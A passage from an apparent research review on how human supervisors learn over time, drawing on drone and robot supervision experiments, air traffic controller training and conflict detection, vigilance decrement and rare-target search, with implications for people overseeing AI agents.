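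The closest equivalent for a supervisor is a new version of an agent. If the old version wrote clumsy code when it was confused and the new one writes elegant code that does the wrong thing, the supervisor will look in the wrong places out of habit. The loss should be smaller than in the experiment, because judging code takes minutes rather than fractions of a second and the signs of good and bad work seldom reverse completely between versions. But supervisors may be just as unaware of it.

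### Why feedback favours speed

The people in the letter experiment heard a tone after every mistake, including every target they missed, but supervisors get no such signal. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback. The neonatal intensive care nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* got such feedback. They could tell that an infant was developing an infection before the blood tests came back positive, and the tests then showed whether they were right.

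Faulty work by agents often has telltale signs, as infections do, so it may well be predictable enough for supervisors to learn to recognize. The feedback they also need in order to learn is less dependable, because they see at once when an agent is idle but may never find out about an error they missed.

Suppose Reviewer A from the earlier example, who catches 40 of the 50 errors in 1,000 pieces of work, eventually hears about one in five of the errors A missed. A then knows of 40 catches and 2 misses, which looks like a hit rate of 95% when the true rate is 80%. Reviewer B, who is more lenient and catches only 25 of the 50, hears about 5 misses and seems to have a hit rate of 83% when the true rate is 50%.

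This also rewards A for becoming more like B. By adopting B's threshold, A would avoid 79 false alarms but miss 15 more errors, and would hear about roughly 3 of them. If an error matters twelve times as much as a needless stop, the 15 errors are as bad as 180 needless stops, far more than the 79 avoided. But the 3 errors A hears about are only as bad as 36, so a careful, honest reviewer who learns from every mistake that comes to light would make the change even though it does more harm than good.

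Some feedback is worse than none because it teaches people the wrong lesson. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* borrows the term "wicked environment" for a setting where this happens. Its example is an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. In a milder version of the same problem, a supervisor who trusts one agent and so rarely checks its work can find few errors, which makes the trust seem justified.

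Practice can therefore leave someone expert at one part of the job and mediocre at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule in professional life. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People are poor at recognizing the limits of their own skill, so a supervisor who excels at keeping eight agents moving may feel just as confident when approving their work.

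### What to plot

A learning curve for supervision needs separate lines for throughput, hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose three people each start with four agents and complete 6 tasks an hour, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. After some months, all three complete 9 tasks an hour, but that increase doesn't show whether their hit rates or false-alarm rates have changed.

| What changed | Tasks per hour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
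|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at spotting errors | 9 | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| More lenient, equally good at spotting errors | 9 | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 |
| Worse at spotting errors | 9 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

These three people have the same throughput. The person in the second row catches the fewest errors but has lost no skill, and may need only a clearer rule about when to object.

The number of agents has to stay fixed along each curve. People usually take on more agents as they gain experience, which mixes the effects of practice and load. If someone's hit rate falls from 80% to 70% as they go from three agents to six, practice may have had no effect, or it may have helped less than the extra agents hurt. Testing the same person with three agents again would separate the two effects.

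Supervisors also get less practice at detecting errors than at working quickly. If 5% of pieces contain an error, a supervisor who has checked 1,000 pieces has had 1,000 chances to get faster but has met only 50 errors, some without noticing. If better agents lower the rate to 1%, the same amount of work contains only 10 errors. A learning curve for error detection should therefore measure practice by the number of errors the supervisor has met and learned about, since hours worked will greatly overstate it.

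## Practice with teams of robots and drones

Most people in experiments with teams of robots or drones were beginners and remained so throughout. Researchers typically trained them for between a few minutes and an hour and a half, then tested them once. We can learn a lot from such experiments about how supervisors perform on their first day, including which errors they miss, but very little about how they perform in their second year.

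### How much practice people had

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, allowed ten minutes for 30 volunteers to be briefed and fill in a questionnaire before they took charge of six simulated drones. In a later version of the maze experiment, Crandall and colleagues trained 12 students and postdoctoral researchers with slides and a practice mission, followed by another practice mission with each of three interfaces. Missions lasted eight minutes, so nobody did more than 56 minutes of full missions in total. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, trained 131 psychology students for about an hour. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, trained newcomers for about an hour and a half.

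Two other studies used professionals. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing, who had supervised drones for 3.2 years on average. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) began with five military drone operators.

| Study | People | Vehicles per person | Preparation | Test |
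|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 30 volunteers | 6 | 10-minute briefing and questionnaire | 170 short tasks |
| Crandall and colleagues | 12 students and postdocs | 8 | Slides, 4 practice missions | Three 8-minute missions |
| Wohleber and colleagues | 131 students | 4 | About 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Hart | 30 people with usable data | 4 | About 1.5 hours, plus a refresher | 4 hours |
| Adams and colleagues | 6 delivery-drone pilots | About 29, then 76 | Their normal job | Two 1-hour sessions |
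| Porat and colleagues | 5 military operators | 5 at first | 4 to 7 years' experience | Several versions, at least a month apart |

A year of full-time supervision is about 1,800 hours, over a thousand times as much practice as Hart's newcomers had. None of these experiments plots anyone's throughput or hit rate over a period that long.

One reason is that few people had such a job. Wohleber and colleagues explain that they needed a simulation because no system with several drones per operator was yet in service. US federal rules also prohibited one person from operating several drones at once in commercial or public safety work, according to ASSURE (2021), a research centre of the Federal Aviation Administration.

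Another reason is that most of these researchers wanted to compare interfaces or kinds of automation, and learning can distort such comparisons. Crandall and colleagues had each person use all three interfaces, in an order that varied from person to person, so each interface came first, second and third about equally often. If everybody collects one more object in each successive mission, each interface gets about the same benefit and the comparison stays fair, but the published averages don't show the improvement. The original records might still contain a short learning curve, since each person did seven missions in a known order.

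### Repeating a session with more drones

Wing's pilots repeated a session on the same day. Wing's drones take orders and make deliveries by themselves. The pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and can pause deliveries. In the last ten minutes of each simulated hour, the weather report changed to conditions that called for a pause.

Adams and colleagues asked the pilots at set moments whether they expected to change the system's status or operability, and marked "no" as wrong if they should already have paused the system. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not reacted about two minutes after the weather changed, and three of those four still hadn't after nearly six minutes. In the second session, only one of the four got the later question wrong, even though more than twice as many drones were in the air.

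Adams and colleagues credit learning, which is plausible, because a pilot who had missed the first change would know to look out for the second. But the pilots may have learned something very narrow, since the change came at the same point in both sessions and they knew roughly when to expect a new weather report. The change also appeared as a line of text on a slide instead of in their usual weather tools, so some of them may have missed it the first time because they weren't used to the display. Practice did not fix every problem, since one pilot failed to pick out an approaching crewed aircraft in both sessions.

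These misses barely show in the overall scores. Pilots answered about 93% of the questions correctly in the first session and 96% in the second, and Adams and colleagues describe the pilots' awareness as good to very good. But most questions concerned periods when no action was necessary. A pilot who never noticed the bad weather could still get 16 of the 18 questions right, or 89%.

Every pilot in the study by Adams and colleagues had more drones in the second session, so the benefit of practice could have cancelled out the harm from the extra drones. Adams and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Starting half the pilots with the larger number would have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect of adding drones.

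The pilots also used the displays and reference materials less in the second session, about 206 times each compared with 263. Around 70% of the drop came from consulting the reference sheet and asking questions less often, so the pilots had mostly learned the rules of the experiment rather than become more efficient.

### Learning which robot to help

In the maze experiments, people had to work out for themselves which robot to attend to first. Crandall and colleagues report that participants developed priorities over several practice missions, often saying them aloud, and that these priorities differed from person to person. So people start to change how they divide their attention within the first hour.

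But an hour was not enough to eliminate some serious mistakes. In an earlier experiment, people with eight robots kept sending them into the maze in the sixth and seventh minutes, when there was too little time left to get them out. They often realised this in the eighth minute and hurried to redirect the robots, but still lost some. The feedback was clear, since a lost robot counted directly against their score, so they may just have needed more missions.

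Crandall and colleagues tried to spare people this learning by having a computer work out good priorities. One interface highlighted the robots the computer recommended, and another chose the robot for the user. People's choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time with the highlights and about 50% of the time when they couldn't see the recommendations, compared with 30% for random choices. Neither interface clearly improved scores.

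When the computer chose the robot, each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the earlier experiment. Crandall and colleagues think people needed the extra time to find out what was happening with a robot they had not picked themselves. If so, choosing which robot to help also helps a supervisor keep track of the team, and some of that awareness is lost when software makes the choice. However, the computer's recommendations, which it had derived from data collected on older equipment, were not very good.

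Changes in equipment can distort a learning curve pieced together from separate experiments. Between the two studies, an upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and people found cities on the map significantly faster. Someone who compared only the times could easily have mistaken this for an improvement in skill.

### Experience and better tools

The military operators in Porat and colleagues' study had five years' experience on average, yet they took five minutes to check the health of one drone. They had to compare 13 readings with a paper checklist, one drone at a time. At that rate, checking five drones would take 25 minutes, so a fault that appeared just after a check could go unseen for most of that time.

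Porat and colleagues then redesigned the display, adding orange and red fault indicators and graphs of how readings had changed. They eventually concluded that an experienced operator with moderate automation could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently. Most of this improvement presumably came from the tools, because years of practice had not made the checklist quick. But the same five people tested each version, so they were also getting used to the simulator.

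Supervising here meant only monitoring the drones' health. When operators also managed the missions and cameras, the limit was three drones. With more than three, teams generally did better than one person supervising the same number, except when similar tasks or overlapping search areas meant the team had to spend effort on coordination. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines this coordination effort in a desktop simulation of remotely piloted aircraft. Crews probably have their own learning curve, since two people who each supervise well may still need practice handing aircraft over to each other.

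### Missed targets

Some experiments measured correct decisions as well as the amount of work done. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, people looked for a target in photographs from six drones and had to answer before each drone left the area. A new interface warned them when time was short and suggested which drone to attend to next. With the interface, they completed 97.3% of the tasks, compared with 95.4% without it, and got 90.4% of all tasks right, compared with 88.4%.

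The improvement was mainly in speed. People reached more photographs in time, but they got about 93% of the tasks they completed right with either interface.

Wohleber and colleagues tracked participants' accuracy over a two-hour mission. In one task, participants counted green diamonds on a map. In a harder one, software marked tanks as enemies, and participants checked whether it had marked a friendly tank or missed an enemy. The two kinds of tank differed only slightly in shape. The software was right 87% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the others.

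Accuracy on the tank task fell in the second hour, most of all with the less reliable software. Between minutes 90 and 105, the drop from the first 15 minutes reached an effect size of about 2, and psychologists call 0.8 large. Accuracy returned to its starting level in the last 15 minutes, so people evidently hadn't lost the ability to tell the tanks apart. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort.

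By the last 15 minutes, each participant had seen more than 50 tank images, but accuracy was no better than at the start. Tiredness may have hidden some learning, since participants were both tiring and learning throughout. Performance on counting held up better, and the group with the more reliable software finished slightly above its starting level.

People also let more images expire unopened after the first 45 minutes, which a sharper eye for tanks would not prevent.

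Surprisingly, people agreed with the software less and less on the tank task as they got tired, especially when it was right only 60% of the time. Wohleber and colleagues estimate that people agreed too often at first and not often enough by the end. Some may have been learning that the software made mistakes. The researchers suggest that others may have begun to ignore it because checking its advice was extra work. We can't distinguish these explanations from agreement rates, since a person can agree after careful thought or without looking. The accuracy figures don't separate missed errors from false alarms, so we can't calculate sensitivity from them.

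### Long missions with little to do

Hart's participants supervised three aircraft and a boat that searched for moving targets. The vehicles used a planning system developed at MIT that lets them divide tasks among themselves while a person sets the goals and approves attacks. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues found that human guidance improved this system's performance by up to 50%, though it did not significantly help with tasks that required fast, precise calculation. The improvement came from having a supervisor at all, so it doesn't show how much more an experienced one would add.

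An earlier experiment with the system used ten-minute missions. Hart stretched the mission to four hours and made the vehicles ten times slower. The mission had only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. Three people at a time sat in a room with snacks, magazines and internet access, and each ran a separate mission.

The mission required people to be busy only 1.9% of the time, but they were busy 11.4% of the time, mostly revising plans and adding searches that nobody had asked for. Video recordings showed that they gave the screen their full attention 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and ignored it 44% of the time. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

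More than a third of the 30 participants destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed neither. More active participants found and destroyed targets faster, but answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately. Their vehicles also tracked known targets less well, apparently because these participants kept interrupting the automation. These are correlations across 30 people, but they suggest that a supervisor can be productive and still have a poor grasp of the situation.

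The winner gave the screen full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up scored almost as well despite spending about two hours in a political debate, and looked back at the mission roughly every 90 seconds. Since a vehicle needed almost an hour to cross the map, a glance every minute or two was probably enough. Checking that rarely would be much riskier with agents that can do damage in seconds.

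Hart's study does not show the effect of practice, even though 16 of the 39 people tested had used the system in the earlier experiment. Hart gave the others equivalent training so that everyone would start at the same level, and analysed all 39 together.

### Gamers and pilots

If training is short, experience gained elsewhere might matter more. Lin (2017) argued that supervising several drones may require distinct skills, and that the US Air Force might need to recruit from new groups. The evidence on video-game players, an obvious candidate, is mixed.

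In the two-hour mission by Wohleber and colleagues, self-rated skill at shooter games explained almost none of the differences in accuracy or in how many images people left unopened. But in a busier version of the simulation, the same group had found that skilled players judged the tanks more accurately. Gaming may help people detect errors under pressure without helping them stay alert when little happens.

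In Hart's study, gamers, who played more than once a week, scored about half a point worse than equally active non-gamers on a two-point scale that combined how many hostile targets people destroyed and how quickly. Hart suspects this was because the gamers were used to constant stimulation. However, gaming made no clear difference to finding or tracking targets, and with three outcomes tested, a result this strong would turn up by chance roughly one time in nine.

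There is even less evidence about pilots. Three of Wing's six pilots were licensed to fly crewed aircraft, which is too few for a useful comparison. Six of Hart's eight best performers had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants, but they may not have had flying experience. None of these studies compares gamers with pilots. A fair comparison would train both groups for weeks first, because an early advantage from being used to a mouse or a map display could disappear as soon as everyone knows the controls.

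## Practice in air traffic control

The robot and drone experiments mostly tested beginners, but many air traffic controllers have directed aircraft for decades. En route controllers handle flights between airports. Each is in charge of a block of airspace, called a sector, and watches it on radar. The controller steps in when an aircraft has to change course, altitude or speed, and hands each flight to a colleague as it leaves the sector.

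For a controller, error detection mainly means spotting conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. Too close commonly means both less than 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Both crews may be following their instructions, so a controller who checked each aircraft separately would miss the conflict. Supervisors of coding agents have the same difficulty when two agents each do good work but make incompatible changes.

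### From the academy to certification

*Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) trains recruits with no experience. They start at an academy in Oklahoma City with a 19-day course on subjects such as weather and air traffic procedures. They then take a specialised course of 37 to 66 days, which includes exercises on simulated traffic. At their first facility, they study the local airspace in a classroom and a simulator, then direct live traffic while an experienced controller supervises. They earn certification for one position at a time, such as a particular sector, until they have qualified on all of them.

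During live training, the instructor can point out a conflict the trainee has missed. Supervisors of AI agents usually lack this kind of feedback.

Full certification takes two to six years from application. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) found that training at en route centres took an average of 3.1 years for people hired in fiscal 2010 and 4.3 years for those hired in 2019. The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*, 2026), so most will not be fully certified before 2028.

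Many trainees never get that far. GAO followed people who applied between fiscal 2017 and 2022:

| Stage reached by 2024 | People | Share of those who started |
|---|---|---|
| Started at the academy | 3,964 | 100% |
| Finished the academy | 2,610 | 66% |
| Certified or still in training | 2,258 | 57% |

Most failures happen before trainees direct any live traffic. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA expects to lose 743 people at the academy in fiscal 2026 and 208 in later training. The National Academies put the academy's failure rate at 26% for fiscal 2024, down from 41% in 2017. AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* gives an official figure of more than 30% for 2024. The 26% figure seems to be a share of all new hires, including experienced controllers who skip the academy.

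As with slow supervisors who quit, these losses could make veterans look better than trainees even if nobody's skill ever changed.

The training records also suggest that much of a controller's expertise is specific to one facility. Many controllers certify at a smaller airport facility first and later move to a busier one, where they have to qualify again. By the National Academies' estimate for fiscal 2018, the first certification took these controllers 1.4 years on average and the second took 1.6 years, even though they had worked as certified controllers for nearly two years in between. The second facility was harder, so their experience may still have helped a lot, but it didn't let them take over unfamiliar traffic within weeks. A supervisor who moves to a different set of AI agents may also need to relearn more than their years of experience suggest.

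### Learning curves in a simplified task

Putting thousands of people through controller training just to study how they learn would be very expensive, so psychologists have instead used a computer game, the Kanfer–Ackerman Air Traffic Controller task, and collected data from more than 3,500 players. Planes wait in a stack of holding positions, and the player moves them down and lands them before they run out of fuel. Rules about wind, weather and type of plane determine which runways each plane can use. Players earn points for landings and lose them for crashes and broken rules.

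The game doesn't require players to spot planes on converging courses, so it is better evidence of how people learn to keep traffic moving than of how they learn to detect errors.

Phillip Ackerman used the air traffic control task to test a theory about which abilities matter at each stage of practice. He correlated people's performance as they practised with their scores on simpler tests (Taatgen, 2001, *A Model of Individual Differences in Learning Air Traffic Control*). The theory predicts that general ability matters most at first, when people are still working out the rules. Perceptual speed, or how fast someone can compare and recognise simple patterns, should matter most in the middle. Psychomotor ability, such as the speed and precision of movements, should matter most once people have turned what they know into automatic routines.

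If the theory is right, a company that picks supervisors by their first-day performance may not get the people who will be best after a year. But general ability should matter for longer in tasks where the right response keeps changing, such as judging whether an agent has followed its instructions.

Lee and Anderson (2001) asked whether learning a complex task is more than the sum of learning its parts. They reanalysed Ackerman's data and split the overall learning curve into smaller pieces, down to individual keystrokes. The improvement in the whole task largely reflected improvement in these small steps. In a follow-up experiment, they tracked people's eye movements and found that much of the speed-up in keystrokes came from changes in attention, as people learned where to look and what they could ignore.

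Anyone measuring a supervisor's learning curve can therefore time each step separately to see which is still improving. These steps include noticing that an agent has stopped, finding its question and writing the answer.

Faster steps don't explain everything. Players' strategies affected their scores even after researchers allowed for how much faster they had become at pressing keys.

Taatgen and Lee's *Production Compilation* models how the speed-up might happen. A beginner recalls an instruction, works out what it means for the plane on the screen, and then acts. When two such steps repeatedly follow each other, the model merges them into a single rule that leads straight from the situation to the action, so the learner no longer has to recall the instruction.

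Real controllers seem to do something similar. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) observes that they may skip planning and decision-making when they know from past experience which action is right. This saves time, but only if the present situation is like the past one.

### When familiar patterns mislead

In *The Influence of Memory for Prior Instances on Performance* (Loft, Humphreys and Neal, 2004), participants repeatedly watched some pairs of aircraft come into conflict and others pass safely. They then judged new pairs, some of which resembled the earlier ones.

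Participants' memories of earlier aircraft pairs helped them detect a conflict faster when the pair resembled one that had conflicted before. The same memories slowed them down, and sometimes led them to miss the conflict, when the pair resembled one that had always passed safely.

Experienced controllers can make similar mistakes. Flight Safety Australia gives the example of a controller who expects two aircraft to fly at the same speed because they are the same type. This is usually about right, which is why the habit forms, but their speeds can differ, for instance because one is heavier or has a stronger headwind.

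The experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot in building expertise, whereas the usual advice is to show people many of them. A supervisor who has approved 200 correct database updates from an agent may find it harder to notice that the 201st, which looks just like the others, updates the wrong database.

### Why experienced controllers intervene more

*Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) compared 13 controllers in Brisbane, who had 15 years' experience on average, with seven trainees in their first year or so. Each person saw 36 pairs of aircraft at the same altitude, one pair at a time, and said whether they would intervene at some point to keep the two aircraft apart. They had tools for measuring distances and projecting courses. At their current speeds, the aircraft in 12 pairs would come within 5 nautical miles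 of each other, while those in the other 24 would pass at least 6 miles apart.

The experienced controllers and the trainees both intervened in every real conflict, but the experienced controllers intervened more often than the trainees when the aircraft would have passed safely.

By the simplest scoring, the experienced group did worse, because it had the same hit rate as the other group but a higher false-alarm rate. Its members seem to have acted on less evidence. However, a loss of sensitivity could have produced much the same results, because neither group's hit rate had room to rise.

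Loft and colleagues offer a better explanation than carelessness. Controllers can't know exactly how fast an aircraft will fly over the next ten minutes, because wind and weight affect its speed. In the model, they imagine a range of possible speeds for each aircraft and intervene if any combination would bring two aircraft too close together. The model assumes experienced controllers allow for speeds up to 2% above or below the current one, and trainees only 1%.

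Suppose two aircraft are flying at 480 knots on paths that cross at a right angle, and each is about ten minutes from the crossing. They are projected to pass 7 miles apart. Each will cover about 80 miles, so a 2% error would put it 1.6 miles ahead of or behind its expected position. The experienced controller allows for that error and intervenes, because the gap could shrink to about 4.7 miles if one aircraft is early and the other late. The trainee allows for only a 1% error, which could shrink the gap to about 5.9 miles, and leaves the aircraft alone.

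The model matched both groups' decisions closely, which suggests that some of the apparent false alarms were sensible precautions. The trainees may have trusted their prediction tools too much. The close match doesn't prove that the model describes how controllers think, since other kinds of caution could produce similar choices.

Bisseret (1981), whose results Loft and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. Trainees distinguished conflicting pairs of aircraft from safe ones more accurately than experienced controllers did. Only 30% of the pairs in which experienced controllers intervened would have come too close. Bisseret concluded that experienced controllers made rough, cautious judgments instead of taking the time to calculate precisely. He thought trainees understood the danger of a collision just as well but did not yet account for it in their decisions.

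When a controller has many aircraft to watch, it makes sense to separate a pair that might conflict instead of calculating precisely whether it will. The calculation might show that the pair is safe, but it takes attention away from all the other aircraft. Asking one crew to change course slightly is quick, and the controller can then stop worrying about that pair. Veterans may therefore judge each pair less accurately than newer controllers do and still run a safer sector.

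It also complicates the earlier argument that visible false alarms and hidden misses would make supervisors more lenient with practice, because these controllers had apparently become more cautious. They differ from most people who supervise AI agents in two ways. Aircraft that come too close show up on radar within minutes, so a controller is likely to hear about a missed conflict. A missed conflict can also kill hundreds of people, while a needless change of course does little harm. Experience may therefore make a supervisor more cautious or more lenient, depending on which mistakes come to light and how much harm they do.

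The evidence for growing caution is fairly thin. Seven trainees is a small sample, and neither study, as described, followed anyone from trainee to veteran. The experienced group in Brisbane was also 13 years older on average and had been through years of selection. Participants saw only one pair of aircraft at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether experience helps controllers find a conflict among dozens.

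### Watching without being in control

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested the judgment of 18 experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposal to let crews choose their own routes and keep their aircraft safely apart while controllers watch for problems. The controllers worked with moderate and heavy traffic, actively directing the aircraft in one condition and only monitoring them in the other.

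The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored and when traffic was heavy. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

One likely reason is that controllers have to think about where an aircraft is and where it is going when they give it an instruction, but can skip this when they only watch. Something similar may have happened in the robot experiments, where people took longer over a robot when the computer had chosen it for them. A supervisor of AI agents who stops giving instructions and only reviews what happens may gain time but lose some understanding of the work.

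Loft and colleagues cite a miss rate of 65% from this experiment but doubt that it reflects real work. In this and similar experiments, controllers had to report only pairs of aircraft that would actually break the separation rule, often without prediction tools, while at work they would intervene well before that point. This is a good reason not to expect such a miss rate in a real control room. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between monitoring and active control, because the strict reporting rule would make detection harder in both.

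Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. But when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a conflict it had missed than when they worked without it. Their experience did not fully protect them from this effect, which may have been due to complacency.

### Errors on the job

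An operational error occurs when a controller lets aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Records of these errors could in principle show whether veterans make fewer of them than newly certified controllers, but a simple count would be misleading because veterans may handle more difficult traffic. The FAA usually sends academy graduates who will work at airports to less complex facilities first, and the busiest facilities draw many of their staff from experienced controllers. A fair comparison would look at people with different amounts of experience who work the same sectors at the same times of day.

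Counts of errors by time since taking over a position have a similar problem. Suppose that 1,000 turns at a position all last at least half an hour, but only 250 last two hours. Even if the risk stayed constant, there would be four times as many errors in the first half-hour as in the fourth. Investigators need to divide the errors in each period by the time that controllers spent working in it.

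The risk probably changes during a controller's time on position, and it could be high at both the start and the end. A controller who has just taken over has to form a picture of traffic that somebody else has been directing. A supervisor has to reorient in the same way when turning to a neglected agent, but the controller has to do it for every aircraft at once. After two hours, the controller knows the traffic but may be tired. Aerospace America describes a 2025 incident in which a controller who had been on position for at least two hours failed to notice that an aircraft was coming in too low, though one incident can't show that the time on position caused the mistake.

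In the United States, the FAA reports that controllers spent an average of 4.0 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.7 in 2008. It wants to raise this to more than five hours through better scheduling, which it says would give it enough working capacity to meet its staffing targets. Adding more turns of the same length might do little harm to safety, but longer turns without a break could well lead controllers to miss more conflicts. The FAA's current heavy use of overtime isn't safe either, since the agency says it causes fatigue.

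### Limits on aircraft per controller

Air traffic organisations manage how many aircraft each controller handles, rather than leaving that to the controller's judgement. In the United States, each en route sector has an alert level for the number of aircraft in it at once. The level is a trigger for action rather than a strict maximum. When traffic managers expect a sector to exceed it, they can reroute or delay flights, or divide the work differently.

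The FAA traditionally bases a sector's initial level on the average time an aircraft spends in it. A sector that takes six minutes to cross gets a level of 10 aircraft, and one that takes nine minutes gets 15, which amounts to 36 seconds of the controller's time per aircraft. This calculation resembles the one for fan-out, with crossing time in place of neglect time plus interaction time. The level stays at 18 for crossing times of 12 minutes or more, although the same arithmetic would allow at least 20. Local managers can then adjust the level for each sector.

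A count of aircraft leaves out much of what makes traffic difficult. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts. Most of those pairs need no thought if the aircraft are far apart or cruising at different altitudes. But if several are climbing or descending through each other's altitudes, the controller has to work out where each will be and when.

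Loft and colleagues describe a measure by Boag, Neal and others (2006) that captures part of this difficulty by counting how often a pair of aircraft will lose or regain the required horizontal or vertical distance. For example, two aircraft might come too close horizontally only after one has climbed safely past the other. They don't conflict, but the controller has to get the order of events right to see that. The measure explained a significant part of how complex controllers found a problem and how long they took to solve it, even though a count of aircraft would not distinguish the problems.

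The same is probably true of AI agents. Six agents working on unrelated tasks may be easier to oversee than three editing the same program, so a limit on the number of agents should account for how much they can interfere with each other.

Limits are also only useful if managers respect them when staff are short. The FAA says it must then reduce traffic, use overtime or both. Newark Airport is a current example of reduced traffic. In 2024 the FAA moved responsibility for the surrounding airspace from Long Island to Philadelphia. Brodsky (2026), in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*, reports that the Philadelphia facility is now nearly 50% below its staffing targets, and that the FAA has limited arrivals and departures at Newark as a result. The remaining controllers therefore don't have to take on all the traffic their missing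 colleagues would have handled.

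## Why error detection can fall while other skills improve

People can miss errors even when their workload is limited and they have time to look. Even as a supervisor gets faster at other parts of the job, detection can fall because the supervisor has been watching for too long, errors have become rare, or the automation has worked so steadily that the supervisor has turned to other things.

### Watching for too long

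The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement in the 1940s, when the air force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer jump round a blank dial once a second for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the long jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that, so most of the decline came early.

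Psychologists disagree about why people miss more the longer they monitor something. Some think monitoring is too dull to hold people's attention. Others think it is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention. An experiment with a simulated, partly automated car favours the second view. People watched for 40 minutes for hazards that the car might fail to handle. They detected fewer as the drive went on, and did worse when the researchers made monitoring harder by varying how often events came and how uncertain their location was. They also reported high workload and stress, which fits the second view better, though boredom can be stressful too.

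If that view is right, extra agents should make the decline worse. A supervisor of eight agents has more events to check than a supervisor of two, and is less sure where the next problem will appear.

The decline is temporary. In the two-hour drone mission described earlier, people's accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes. So a supervisor's hit rate at 10 a.m. may be a poor predictor of their hit rate at noon.

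Practice probably won't remove the decline, because it affects people who already know the task well. Recognising a double jump, for example, doesn't take months of training. Practice might reduce the decline for signs that always mean the same thing, since people in the letter experiments eventually needed little attention to spot them.

A common objection is that these laboratory tasks are far duller than real work. Someone who supervises coding agents writes instructions, answers questions and reads results instead of monitoring a dial. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds another difference: signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A finished ticket also remains available to check. The vigilance decrement should therefore matter most to supervisors who watch agents live and have to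 stop a bad command before it runs.

### Rare errors

One problem with reviewing finished work is that most of it is fine. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers searched pictures of jumbled objects for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation in which people adjust two thresholds: how much an object must look like a target before they report it, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. They also look at fewer of the objects in each picture and answer "nothing there" sooner, according to airport X-ray research summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners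 Search for Threats*. A supervisor might similarly skim finished work and close the file early.

Some of these misses are slips in responding. In one experiment, people had seen the target but had already pressed the key for "nothing there", and they could catch the mistake when the researchers let them correct their last answer. Repeated permission requests from software make the same slip more likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

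Trained screeners, too, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although weapons were rare again.

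Caruso and colleagues attribute the rise in detection after a run of frequent targets to a change in criterion, not sharper eyesight. People need less evidence to report a target. Wolfe's group had also tried seven remedies on other volunteers, such as forcing them to answer more slowly or having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and that they also raised false alarms.

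Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and also found that, overall, when targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists call a large effect. Sensitivity barely changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Individual experiments sometimes find a loss of sensitivity, but the loss in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* was tiny compared with the shift in criterion.

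The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which often means that unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

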